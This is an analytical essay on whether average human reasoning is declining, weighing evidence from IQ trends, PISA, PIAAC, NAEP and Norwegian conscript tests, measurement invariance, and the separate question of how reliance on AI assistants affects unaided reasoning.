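# Whether the Quality of Human Reasoning Can Be Measured over Time, and What That Means for Reliance on AI Assistants

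## What is being measured and why impressions do not settle it

Reasoning quality is how well people draw conclusions from evidence, judge claims and sources, and match their confidence to what they know. Psychologists have tested parts of it for more than a century, mostly with intelligence tests, and governments have added large surveys of how well schoolchildren and adults read and calculate. It is still hard to say whether the average person reasons better or worse than a generation ago, because each test covers only part of reasoning, and both the people taking the tests and the effort they make change over time.

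The best-known long-run finding is that average IQ scores rose from one generation to the next, which psychologists now call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who published on it in 1984. Scores rose about three points a decade between the 1930s and the 1970s in the United States and other Western countries, according to an article that Transcend reposted. Such changes are usually measured in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are, and one SD is 15 points on an IQ scale. Over four decades, the rise comes to 12 points, or 0.8 SD, enough to put an average test-taker of the 1970s ahead of nearly 80% of those in the 1930s. The cause is still unsettled, but ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* lists better nutrition, smaller families, earlier schooling and more complex surroundings among the candidates. It also reports that scores later fell in several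 European countries.

A newer worry concerns AI assistants, meaning chatbots and agents built on large language models that answer questions or do tasks on request. Relying on one is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note or a calculator, to reduce mental work. Complaints about offloading go back at least to Plato, who has Socrates object that writing will make learners forgetful. The psychologists Protzko and Schooler quote this passage in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* as an early case of blaming a technology for the decline of the young. The age of the complaint is little evidence for or against it. Socrates may well have been right that writing weakens memory but wrong to consider it a bad trade.

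### Ability, disposition and judgement in practice

In March 2019 the BBC News website ran a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory and thinking skills less severe than dementia. Some readers read that eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the chances of the condition by 50%. Others were given the same finding as counts, and read that about 9 in 100 of the frequent mushroom eaters had a diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 people who ate less than one portion. The two versions were part of an experiment run inside the live story, and Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) later analysed it in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*.

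A reader of the 50% version needs enough arithmetic to see that a fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both "50%", so she can learn almost nothing about her own risk from the figure until she knows the starting point. This is *ability*, what a person can do when she tries. She also has to bother to ask "half of what?", which is a matter of *disposition*. When the claim reaches her on a screen, she has to consider who did the study, whether people who eat a lot of mushrooms also differ in other ways, and how sure one finding should make her. This is *judgement in practice*, which includes weighing sources and calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

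People can be strong on one of these and weak on another. An accountant skimming the story on a train could do the sum but doesn't. His neighbour is shaky on percentages but asks straight away who paid for the research. A third reader works out the risk correctly, then believes the story entirely because it was on the BBC. Mistakes of this kind can do harm. In 1995 British media reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking them, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. *Words or numbers?* reports that the absolute increase in risk was only 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000.

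The gap between ability and disposition also shows up in the laboratory. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people answer 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The answer is 5p. Large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, though no one doubts they could do the subtraction. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, use the problem to argue that IQ tests leave out a good part of thinking. They report that performance on probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks correlates with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation. "Myside bias", the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes, was virtually unrelated to intelligence in their university samples. Such samples contain few low scorers, which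 lowers correlations, but Stanovich and West say a wide gap remains after correcting for that.

Disposition is harder to measure than ability because telling people to do their best changes how they would normally think, so researchers mostly use questionnaires. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, review 25 years of work on a questionnaire in which people say whether they agree, for example, that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. Scores predict performance on many reasoning problems, often even after researchers control for cognitive ability. They do not predict who avoids myside bias, which is odd because avoiding it is close to the definition of open-mindedness. It seems that people can say they weigh contrary evidence without actually doing so.

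A Norwegian survey found a similar split among ordinary adults. Dahlgren, Furuseth-Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *The Norwegian public's ability to assess treatment claims*, tested whether people understood 30 ideas needed to judge health claims, such as that an outcome can be associated with a treatment without being caused by it. For at least 13 of the 30, fewer than half of adults showed that they understood the idea. Yet most said they would be likely to find out what a claim was based on, and few thought it was easy to tell whether a claim was based on research. Only 771 of the 4,500 people invited took part, so the exact levels are uncertain. Still, asking only about intentions would have given a much more favourable impression than giving only the test.

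A test score does not cleanly separate these factors. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, has no consequences for the pupils who sit it, and *Identifying low test-taking effort during low-stakes tests* points out that results on such tests reflect effort as well as ability. If scores fall, pupils may be less able or may care less about the test. The questions may also have become harder for equally able pupils as the world changed, which psychometricians call a failure of measurement invariance.

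### Which change, in whom, and with what help

*Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task with no AI assistant available, and *assisted performance* is how well the same person does it with one. With an assistant, the mushroom reader may get from "50%" to "19 in 100 against 9 in 100" in seconds. That is excellent assisted performance, but it does not show how well she would interpret the next headline alone. Someone might produce better work every year with an assistant while getting steadily worse without it, so we cannot say whether a person is reasoning better or worse without specifying which kind of performance we mean.

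An average can also hide how much individuals differ. Farmer and colleagues asked 189 readers of the 50% version to guess the actual risks. The median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, very close to the true 19 and 9, because guesses that were too high and too low cancelled out. But individual readers did badly. Their median error on the higher figure was 11 points, compared with zero for people who had read the counts and only had to remember them, even though about 80% of the participants had a degree. In the same way, a population's average reasoning could stay the same while the best reasoners improved and the weakest got worse.

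A population's average reasoning ability can fall because individuals get worse over time. It can also fall without any individual getting worse, if older people die and younger people who reason less well take their place. The Flynn effect is a difference between generations. The fear about AI assistants involves both kinds of change. An experienced analyst might stop checking figures and lose the skill, and children might never learn to check them. Those children would not have lost a skill, but they would appear in population data as a difference between generations.

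### Two questions that need different evidence

Whether average reasoning has changed is a separate question from whether reliance on AI assistants changes it. People tend to confuse the two and treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

A decline in human reasoning would not show that AI caused it. Suppose unaided reasoning has declined for ten years. In that time, people's phones, schools, reading habits and sleep also changed, and they lived through a pandemic. Daily Nous' *Are Human Reasoning Abilities Declining?* summarises the journalist John Burn-Murdoch's case for decline, which dates its start to the early to mid 2010s, years before anyone had a capable chatbot. AI might have made an existing decline worse, but the trend alone would not show that.

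Experiments also cannot settle whether a population's average reasoning ability is changing. Researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant and then test everyone unaided. A difference between the groups would be good evidence that the assistant caused it in those people, on that task, over that period. Applying the result to a population requires knowing how many people use assistants in that way and what else affects the average. If, hypothetically, heavy use lowered test scores by 0.2 SD and one person in ten were a heavy user, the population average would drop by 0.02 SD, or 0.3 of an IQ point. Slightly better schooling would cancel that drop, and the average would show no decline even though heavy users were harmed.

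### Why the impression of decline is weak evidence

Several things could make thinking seem to have got worse even if people's reasoning has not changed, so the impression does not settle the question, though many people feel that it does. Anyone with a phone can now post an opinion in public without a publisher, so foolish remarks that once went no further than the dinner table reach millions. The foolish remarks of 1970 are mostly forgotten, but its good books are still available, which makes the contrast with the present look greater. People also used to share more of the same errors, which passed for good sense because everyone held them. Errors are now more varied, and people notice other people's more easily than their own. The observer may also have grown wiser with age, moved into worse company, or been arguing with bots.

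Explanations that do require a real change are just as easy to list. They include worse schooling, environmental toxins, and platforms that reward short, angry posts. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely if that hypothesis is true. The impression that people seem stupider lately does little to support a real decline, because we would expect to hear it either way.

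Research on a related belief partly supports this. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey items that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morals were changing. A majority reported decline on 84% of the items. In a separate study, participants of all ages said the decline began around the time they were born, and saw none in the decades before. Yet when pollsters asked only about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before, the answers barely changed over the years. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. Consistent with this, participants thought that the individuals they knew personally had become better people over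 15 years.

The word "illusion" is stronger than the evidence for it. Scott Alexander, in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, objects that most of the series on actual conduct run only from about 2000 to 2015, and that the statistics make large changes look negligible. In one of those series, the share of Americans who find others trustworthy fell from about 45% to 30% over some fifty years, yet the year of the survey explains only 0.8% of the variance in answers. Alexander is unsure whether he is reading that number correctly, but the arithmetic is consistent with his reading. Individual yes-or-no answers at those levels have a variance of about 0.234, and a steady 15-point decline adds only 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019, which is 0.8% of the total. Mastroianni and Gilbert count a figure that small as no meaningful change, even though it can correspond to a one-third fall in trust. *Bad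 to worse?* (2026) finds that the 177 items include more than 70 distinct questions, and that mixing them can hide a trend. With the wording held fixed, Americans' satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics clearly fell over time, although a question about whether moral values were getting better or worse showed no clear trend.

These objections leave open whether morals declined, but they do much less to show that the impression of decline is good evidence. Majorities reported decline on most items across seventy years, and an impression that people report in nearly every period can't be used to tell which periods were bad. Alexander's explanation for the birth-year pattern is that each generation judges by the standards it grew up with. The same idea extends naturally to reasoning. Someone who learned to value spelling and mental arithmetic will correctly notice that young people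 who put their effort elsewhere spell worse, but will also take this as a sign that they reason worse.

The evidence on reasoning itself is thinner. *Kids these days* (Protzko and Schooler, 2019) asked 134 American adults whether children had become more or less intelligent since the respondents were young. On average they saw no change, so the general belief that morals are declining does not simply carry over to intelligence. Respondents who did better on a short vocabulary test were more inclined to see a decline, although Protzko and Schooler note that American intelligence scores were still rising at the time. With so small a sample and a *p*-value of 0.036, that result could easily be a fluke, but the same pattern appeared for reading among 1,500 adults, where better-read respondents believed more firmly that children no longer enjoy it. In a further experiment, Protzko and Schooler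 randomly told people that they were either very well read or very badly read. This changed how much people remembered enjoying books as children, which in turn very slightly changed how much decline they saw.

An impression based on biased memory can still be correct. Protzko and Schooler concede that they cannot rule out real declines, and Burn-Murdoch reports a fall in leisure reading. An impression would carry weight if it rested on a fixed point of comparison, but most people lack one. A teacher who has set the same exam for twenty years to similar groups of students has one, and can look up the marks instead of relying on an impression.

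## The view that average reasoning is getting worse

The best evidence for decline comes from records like this teacher's, but kept for whole populations. Burn-Murdoch's 2025 article in the *Financial Times* draws on several such records and puts the peak of reasoning in the early 2010s. According to Daily Nous's list of his evidence, average scores have fallen for teenagers in reading, mathematics and science, and for adults in literacy and numeracy. More 18-year-olds also report difficulty thinking, concentrating or learning new things, though this is weaker evidence because it depends on how they see themselves.

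Burn-Murdoch does not think that human brains have changed biologically. He blames "a shift in our relationship with information", from looking things up on finite web pages to scrolling through endless feeds while notifications interrupt. If he is right, someone could have the same raw capacity as her parents but less practice at following long arguments and less patience for them. Her disposition to reason would weaken first, then her ability as she got out of practice, and the loss might be reversible.

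That is really two claims, that reasoning has fallen and that feeds are to blame. The evidence for the first is much better.

### Fifteen-year-olds

The latest PISA results came out after Burn-Murdoch wrote, and they are worse than the ones he had. The test is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took it in 2025. The OECD reports that average scores across its members fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025. Scores in the other participating countries fell less, by 16 points in reading and 8 in mathematics.

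The subjects did not all start falling at the same time, as the figures in the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* show:

| Subject | Change 2015–2025 | Change 2022–2025 | Long-run peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 | −14 | 2012 |
| Mathematics | −22 | −9 | Close to its 2003 level until 2018 |
| Science | −7 | No significant change | 2009 |

One standard deviation (SD) on the PISA scale is roughly 100 points, so reading scores fell by about 0.28 SD in ten years. An average reader in 2025 would have outscored about 39% of students in 2015. PISA and IQ tests are different, but this decline is faster than the Flynn effect, which raised IQ scores by about 0.2 SD a decade.

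The OECD estimates that students of this age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, so the fall in reading would equal nearly a year and a half of schooling. But it warns against applying that figure mechanically. By its rough estimates, a year of schooling adds about 34 points in reading in Scotland but only 12 in the United States. A 20-point fall would then equal seven months of learning in Scotland and twenty in the United States.

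Sources give at least three figures for the 2025 reading average. The average for all OECD countries is 461. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) gives 463, which leaves out Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Spain because the OECD excludes them when it compares scores over time. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026) gives 466, down from a high of 501 in 2012. Thomas does not say which countries this covers, but it is probably the 23 members that the OECD follows in its chart going back to 2000. All three figures can be right, but comparing a figure from one group of countries with a figure from another gives a false change. For example, subtracting 461 from 501 gives a fall of 40 points, but the fall in Thomas's series is 35.

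Schleicher reports that reading scores fell significantly between 2018 and 2025 in 56 of the 74 education systems with comparable data. Over the past decade, reading scores trended down by 64 points in Iceland and 55 in Finland, but by only 7 in Japan and the United Kingdom, and they trended up by 34 in Türkiye. These differences are a problem for the idea that feeds are to blame, because Japanese and British teenagers have phones too. They may use them differently, or their schools may make up for the damage, but something that nearly every teenager has cannot by itself explain why scores fell nine times as far in Iceland as in Japan.

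The OECD also found that reading scores fell by 20 points among students from better-off families between 2022 and 2025, but by only 4 among disadvantaged students. If growing poverty were the cause, scores would be expected to fall more among disadvantaged students. The OECD also found that changes in who takes the test do not explain the overall decline.

Yet the gap between the best and worst readers widened slightly over the same three years. Students at the 90th percentile lost about 13 points, less than advantaged students lost on average. Both can be true because many advantaged students are not top readers, and the middling or weak readers among them probably account for much of the group's decline.

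Reading scores had been falling since 2012, so the pandemic can't explain the whole decline. The length of school closures also doesn't predict the size of the losses. In the spring of 2020, Sweden kept its schools open, while Costa Rica and Colombia closed theirs for around 20 weeks. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 21 points in Sweden and 9 in Colombia, and did not change significantly in Costa Rica. The pandemic may still have done lasting damage in other ways, such as by getting students used to missing school. Among fourth-grade students in OECD countries, the share absent at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

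Some of the decline seems to start well before the teenage years. Schleicher compares PISA with PIRLS, a reading test taken mainly by 9- and 10-year-olds, and reports that most of the falls in PISA reading followed earlier falls in PIRLS. Teenagers' use of social media can't have caused a decline that was already visible at ten. Burn-Murdoch's account could still hold if younger children, or the parents who might have read to them, were spending more time on screens.

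The OECD attributes the decline to many small forces acting together. Besides screens and absence, it points to less reading for pleasure, more disruption in class and worsening attitudes to school. Reading performance tended to fall further in countries where more students came to see school as a waste of time (a correlation of 0.53 between improving attitudes and better reading trends). The correlation is fairly strong, but the effect could run either way, since teenagers who struggle to read may come to find school pointless. These causes are all social, as Burn-Murdoch says, but most have little to do with feeds.

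### Adults and school leavers

Low scores at fifteen would matter less if people caught up later. To check whether they do, the OECD took the average reading score of people born around 1993, who were fifteen when PISA ran in 2009. It compared this with the literacy of adults born in the same years, using results from PIAAC, its survey of adult skills, from their late teens or early twenties and again from about thirty. In England, Norway, Germany and Japan, literacy kept rising until about thirty. In Korea and Hungary it rose and then fell back to roughly its level at fifteen, and in Italy and Spain it showed no significant overall change. The OECD converted scores from one test to the other, so small differences mean little. This group also sat PISA before the decline in reading began, so its progress cannot show whether today's weaker readers will catch up.

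The direct evidence on adults comes from the 2023 round of PIAAC, which covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The OECD published the results in December 2024 as *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?*. Over roughly a decade, literacy rose significantly only in Denmark and Finland, and stayed level or fell in the other countries with comparable results. Numeracy rose in eight countries, with the largest gains in Finland and Singapore. In the United States, literacy fell by about 12 points between 2017 and 2023.

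In Finland, adults' results improved while fifteen-year-olds had one of the largest falls in reading anywhere. An average for everyone aged 16 to 65 changes slowly, because only a small group turns 16 each year and another passes 65. If the people leaving had less schooling than those entering, the average can rise even while teenagers' results get worse. If the PISA decline is real and lasting, most of its effect on adult averages is still to come.

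A change of a few points between rounds of PIAAC could also come from changes in the test or in who took it. Everyone who took the 2023 assessment used a tablet, whereas people in the first round used a computer or paper. Many countries found it harder to get people to take part, and populations had grown older and included more immigrants, some of them tested in a second language. A broad pattern across more than twenty countries is harder to dismiss, but for literacy it is better described as "flat or falling" than as a general collapse.

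American school leavers also did worse. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's main test of what students know, uses its own questions and samples. In 2024, the average reading score of twelfth-graders, who are mostly 17 or 18, was the lowest on record, 3 points below 2019 and 10 points below 1992. Their mathematics score was also 3 points below 2019, and the lowest since the current series began in 2005. These results fit a general decline better than they fit Burn-Murdoch's dates, because more than half of the fall in reading since 1992 had happened by 2005, before the first iPhone. Reading scores then recovered a little and held until about 2013, before falling again.

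### IQ scores in the United States

School tests partly measure what schools teach. If students read worse because they read fewer books in class, their reasoning might not have declined. Intelligence tests measure reasoning more directly because many of their puzzles need little knowledge.

The largest recent American study is *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023). It used data from 394,378 adults who grew up in the United States and took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. The survey included some reasoning questions. In matrix reasoning, people chose the shape that completed a pattern, and in letter and number series they chose what came next. Verbal reasoning questions mixed logic, vocabulary and general knowledge. From 2011, some people also worked out what a marked cube would look like after being turned.

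Dworak and colleagues compared people of the same age in different years. They took everyone aged 18, for instance, and estimated how much the average score changed per year of testing, then did the same for each age up to 60. The table gives the average of these 43 yearly changes, in SDs:

| Type of question | Unadjusted | Adjusted for education and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | −0.009 | −0.014 |
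| Letter and number series | −0.012 | −0.019 |
| Verbal reasoning | +0.002 | −0.007 |
| Overall, without rotation | −0.013 | −0.023 |
| Three-dimensional rotation (2011–2018) | +0.030 | +0.013 |

Scores fell in two of the four areas, stayed roughly flat in verbal reasoning and rose in mental rotation. Over twelve years, overall scores fell by about 2 IQ points unadjusted, or 4 adjusted. Adjusted scores fell fastest among 18- to 22-year-olds, as we would expect if the upbringing or schooling of recent generations had become worse.

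Later volunteers were better educated, so Dworak and colleagues compared people with similar education. This adjustment makes a large difference to the result, and it is not obviously right. Suppose that four people would score 90, 100, 110 and 120, and that only the top two go to college. The averages are 95 for those who don't go and 115 for those who do. If the person scoring 100 also goes to college, the averages become 90 and 110. Both have fallen by 5 points, although nobody's score has changed. The adjustment is appropriate if later volunteers were better educated because the survey happened to attract more graduates. To the extent that more Americans were going to college, it exaggerates the decline.

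A bigger problem is that the participants were not a representative sample of the country. They found the survey themselves and took it unsupervised. Dworak and colleagues say that many early participants probably heard about it from instructors, at conferences or on academic websites, while later ones were more likely to come from social media and news articles. Scores could have fallen because the volunteers became more like the general population. Later volunteers may also have tried less hard on the puzzles because the survey was advertised as a personality survey, but that would not easily explain why scores rose on rotation questions, the hardest kind. Dworak and colleagues say that the lower scores may not reflect a decline in intelligence.

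Other American studies have mixed results. In one that Dworak and colleagues review, adults' vocabulary scores fell by about 0.08 SD a decade between 1974 and 2016, after adjusting for age, education and year of birth. In others, children's mathematics scores rose between 1986 and 2012, and adolescents' scores on non-verbal puzzles showed no overall change between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. Taken alone, the American evidence for falling IQ would be weak.

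### Norwegian brothers

The evidence is better in Norway, where for decades nearly all young men took the same kind of ability test when the army called them up. The test covered arithmetic, word similarities and patterns of shapes. Because it was compulsory, the results don't depend on who chose to take part, as they do in an online survey. Average scores rose for men born from the early 1960s to about 1975, then fell for those born later.

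Such a fall could happen in two ways. Something in young Norwegians' surroundings might have lowered their scores. Or families whose children tend to score low might have become a larger share of the population, by having more children or by moving to Norway. The average would then fall even if nothing had changed within any family. Some researchers favoured the second kind of explanation, including the claim that less intelligent parents were having more children.

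Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers to separate score changes within families from changes in which families have more children. In a hypothetical case, one family's sons all score 110 and another's all score 90. In the first period each family has one son, so the average is 100. In the second period the high-scoring family has one more son and the low-scoring family has three more, so the average falls to 95. The whole fall comes from the low-scoring family having more sons, because scores within each family have not changed.

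Suppose instead that each family has one more son in the second period, and that both boys score 5 points lower than their older brothers. The average again falls from 100 to 95, but this time scores also fall within each family.

Comparing brothers can distinguish these two cases, although population averages cannot. Full brothers have the same parents, so comparing them removes the effect of which kinds of parents have the most children. Each brother gets a random half of each parent's genes, so being older brings no genetic advantage. If the Norwegian decline had come only from changes in which families had children, it should have disappeared within families, but Bratsberg and Rogeberg recovered the rise, the turning point and the later fall from differences between brothers.

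Younger brothers tend to score slightly lower than older ones whatever year they were born in, so a comparison of brothers has to allow for birth order. Researchers can do this because the age gap between brothers varies. Birth order alone would lower a second son's score by about the same amount whether he was born two years after the first or ten, while a decline over time would produce a larger difference between brothers born further apart.

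This is the strongest evidence that the fall in IQ scores came from people's surroundings. It covers only men, and the comparison uses only families with at least two sons. It also doesn't identify which part of their surroundings was responsible. Dworak and colleagues list possible causes from the study, including changes in education and nutrition, worse health and more exposure to media. Comparing brothers also doesn't rule out a failure of measurement invariance, which would lower the younger brother's score too.

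### Why several falling tests might mean more than one

Those who think reasoning is declining argue that scores on several tests have fallen for a shared reason. Any one score might have fallen because of a fault in the test, such as outdated questions in a school test or a change in who takes an online survey. But it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated faults lowered scores on different tests at the same time. They think a simpler explanation is that the people taking the tests have lost something all of them require, such as the ability to concentrate on a problem and work it through.

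Falling scores on several tests are more persuasive evidence of worse reasoning if the tests are independent. The three PISA subjects are not very independent, since the same students take them in the same session. The OECD reports that countries with the largest falls in reading also tended to have the largest falls in mathematics and science. Latvia's scores, for example, fell by 45 points in reading, 23 in mathematics and 25 in science in three years. Scores may have fallen together because students reason less well, because weaker reading made the questions harder in every subject, or because students tried less hard on the whole test.

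Science scores fit this view less well. Within countries, students' science and reading scores correlate at 0.87, and the science test requires students to interpret data, spot flaws in studies and judge whether evidence supports a claim. If students were losing their general ability to reason, science scores should have fallen nearly as much as reading scores, but over ten years they fell by a quarter as much. The OECD concludes that the pattern "does not suggest a uniform erosion of students' skills". Between 2018 and 2022, students' success rates fell most on reading tasks with longer texts and least on tasks that involved finding a single piece of information. By 2025 the decline had spread more evenly across types of task, but students still had particular difficulty with long texts. This pattern fits a loss of sustained attention to text better than a general loss of reasoning.

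NAEP, PIAAC and the Norwegian conscript tests are much more independent of PISA, but their declines did not begin together. The Norwegian decline began with men born after about 1975, who took the army's test from the mid-1990s onwards, long before social media feeds existed. PISA reading scores started falling after 2012, while mathematics scores held up until 2018. A single cause that appeared in the early 2010s cannot explain all of these declines. Someone who believes in a common loss could reply that a slow decline was already under way in some countries and that phones made it worse. That may be true, but it abandons the shared starting date, which was the original reason for suspecting phones.

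## The view that scores have changed but reasoning has not

All of these scores could have fallen without anyone reasoning worse. The psychologist Arthur Jensen likened using test scores to judging people's heights from their shadows. This works at any one moment, because taller people cast longer shadows. But if you measure one group in June and another in December, when the sun is lower, the December group will seem taller. Fuchs (2025) uses the analogy in a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, to warn against comparing raw scores from different decades.

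The best argument for this view comes from the earlier rise in scores. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which average IQ scores rose by about 30 points worldwide between 1909 and 2013. If that were a rise in general intelligence, the average person of 1909 would have an IQ of 70 by 2013 standards. In the United States, people who score below 70 are exempt from the death penalty because of intellectual disability. It isn't credible that half the adults of 1909 belonged in that group. Much of the rise must have been in something narrower than general intelligence, such as familiarity with the kinds of puzzle that IQ tests contain. Scores could therefore also fall by 4 or 5 points without people reasoning much worse.

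Flynn held a version of this view. As Fuchs recounts, he argued in 1987 that IQ tests do not measure real intelligence, only abilities that a society happens to value. By 2012 he thought that people really had improved at particular skills, such as sorting objects into abstract categories and reasoning about hypothetical cases, because schools had taught them to look at the world through what he called "scientific spectacles". His later position is easier to believe but less reassuring, because if such skills can improve when schools and jobs demand them, they can also get worse when the demand goes away.

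### How a question can get harder

Psychometricians, who study how tests work, often describe a test question with this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a person answers the question correctly. θ (theta) is the person's ability, on a scale with an average of 0 and an SD of 1. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance rises with ability. If a is high, people slightly above the question's difficulty do much better than people slightly below it, while if a is close to zero, everyone has about the same chance.

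A woman of average ability (θ = 0) has a 1/2 chance of correctly answering a question with a = 1 and b = 0, since exp(0) is 1. If the difficulty rises to 0.5, her chance falls to 1/2.65, or about 38%, since exp(0.5) is about 1.65. Her ability is unchanged. If 5 of the 20 questions on a test become harder in this way, she loses about 0.12 of a mark on each, or 0.6 of a mark in total. On a test where scores have an SD of 4 marks, a fall of that size in the average would look like a loss of about 2 IQ points.

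Psychometricians call this *item drift*. Its absence, *measurement invariance*, means that a and b stay the same from year to year, so people of equal ability have the same chance of a correct answer whenever they take the test.

A test question can become easier or harder even if its wording stays the same. People got better at defining "terminate" after the film *The Terminator* came out and worse at defining "Kremlin" after *Gremlins*, though their intelligence had not changed. Fuchs takes both examples from the psychologist Wicherts.

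Researchers check for drift by fitting two models to the answers. The first allows people of equal ability to have somewhat different chances of answering a question correctly in different years. The second keeps those chances the same across years, so that only people's ability can change. If the second model fits much worse, some questions have drifted. If it fits almost as well, researchers usually treat the change in scores as a change in ability.

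This check can detect 5 questions drifting in difficulty away from the other 15, but it can't detect all 20 drifting together, because only the difference θ − b affects the chance of a correct answer. If all 20 questions became harder by 0.5, people would answer exactly as they would if everyone's ability had fallen by 0.5, and no one could tell from the answers which had happened.

Drift explains at least one reported decline. French adults' scores on the Wechsler scale, a widely used IQ test, seemed to fall between 1999 and 2009, but Fuchs reports that a later analysis traced the fall to drifting questions and that ability had risen. In several Wechsler scales, more than half the questions had drifted, which made the trend look about 3 IQ points a decade worse than it was. Drift can also exaggerate gains. On some puzzle tests, certain questions became easier over time, and younger people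 tend to solve pattern puzzles with different strategies from older people.

### The Norwegian test, part by part

The comparison of Norwegian brothers could not show whether men born later reasoned worse or the test had become outdated. An outdated test is a serious possibility because the army has used the same questions since the 1950s.

Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, examined the three parts of the test separately. Scores rose until 1993 mainly because men got better at the shape puzzles, then fell mainly because later men did worse on the word and number questions. A fall in general ability should instead have lowered scores on all three parts, and most on the parts that depend most on it. Nordmo and colleagues conclude that a change in general ability explains neither the rise nor the fall.

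According to a RiotIQ post, the charts in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* show that scores on the shape puzzles have held steady for about a generation, while arithmetic scores have fallen below their 1957 level. The post says Nordmo and colleagues think that some of the test's words have become old-fashioned, and that Norwegian schools now spend less time on calculation by hand and more on mathematical concepts.

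This fits the comparison of brothers well. A boy born ten years after his brother would have met the old-fashioned words less often and done fewer sums on paper. He would score lower even if he reasoned just as well, and the cause would be his surroundings, as Bratsberg and Rogeberg found. The fall in scores is not in doubt, and TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* reports that it was larger than the raw data showed.

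Failing to recognise a word that has gone out of use is no evidence of how well someone reasons. But if young men have become worse at arithmetic, they have lost a real skill. Letting it go may have been sensible, since everyone carries a calculator, but people who can't do rough sums in their heads are less likely to notice when a figure in the news is impossible.

In *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, the blogger Cremieux draws a much stronger conclusion from the Norwegian results, that the intelligence of populations has barely changed beyond what shifts in demographics would predict. Cremieux bases this on the model fitting unacceptably badly whenever Nordmo and colleagues forced the parts of the test to stay equally hard for men of equal general ability. The poor fit doesn't support that conclusion, because a tape measure that has stretched can't show that people have stayed the same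 height any more than it can show that they have grown. RiotIQ concludes more carefully that the test cannot show whether the young men of 1993 were smarter than their parents or their children. Still, the steady scores on shape puzzles are some evidence against a broad decline, because those puzzles depend least on vocabulary and schooling.

### Two puzzle tests that disagree

If words and sums go out of date, puzzles made of shapes should give a fairer comparison. Two recent studies used such puzzles with German speakers and checked for drift, but one found a large fall and the other a large rise.

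| | Oberleiter and colleagues | Fuchs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19,474 secondary school students in Germany | 1,223 German speakers, mostly adults |
| Years tested | 2012, 2018, 2022 | 2001, 2011, 2018, 2024 |
| Average age | Just under 16 | 43 to 50 |
| Task | Continue a sequence of figures | Fill the gap in a grid of figures |
| Change per decade | −4.7 to −5.2 IQ points | +4 IQ points |

The German students took their test during PISA sessions and had 14 minutes for 16 questions. Each question showed a sequence of three figures and asked for two missing elements, and students got a mark only if both were right. Between 2012 and 2022, scores fell by 0.34 to 0.38 SD, depending on whether Oberleiter and colleagues used the fitted model or the raw marks. Their figures per decade are slightly too low because they count 2012 to 2022 as eleven years. Over ten years, the fall is 5.1 to 5.7 IQ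 points.

The test passed the check for drift. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, assuming that the questions worked the same way over time lowered the fit from 0.968 to 0.964, which is within the 0.01 drop that Oberleiter and colleagues had decided to accept. They conclude that the students' ability itself fell, and that a change in the test's format cannot explain the result.

But students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022, and the check can't rule out that this change lowered scores. If the screen made every puzzle slightly harder, the questions would have drifted together, and the check can't detect that kind of drift. The timing also gives reason to suspect the switch. Most of the fall came between 2012 and 2018, when scores dropped by 0.25 SD in the fitted model and 0.33 in raw marks. Between 2018 and 2022, when everyone used a computer, they fell by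 only 0.05 to 0.09 SD, or about one IQ point. The switch to computers could explain all of the decline except this smaller fall.

In *The Other Type of Flynn Effect*, Cremieux raises a different objection: the students themselves changed, because secondary schools became less selective and the make-up of Germany's young population shifted. The point about selection seems weak, since nearly all German 15-year-olds are at school, but the one about population is better, because Oberleiter and colleagues adjusted only for sex.

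The students' ages give another reason for doubt. In the 2012 sample, ages had an SD of 0.29 years, which is what you would expect if birthdays were spread evenly over a single year. The later samples had SDs of 0.52 and 0.55, but the SD can't exceed 0.5 for students born within a single year. Unless those figures are wrong, the later samples included students from outside the age range covered in 2012. If these extra students tended to be weaker, the average would have fallen without anyone getting worse at puzzles.

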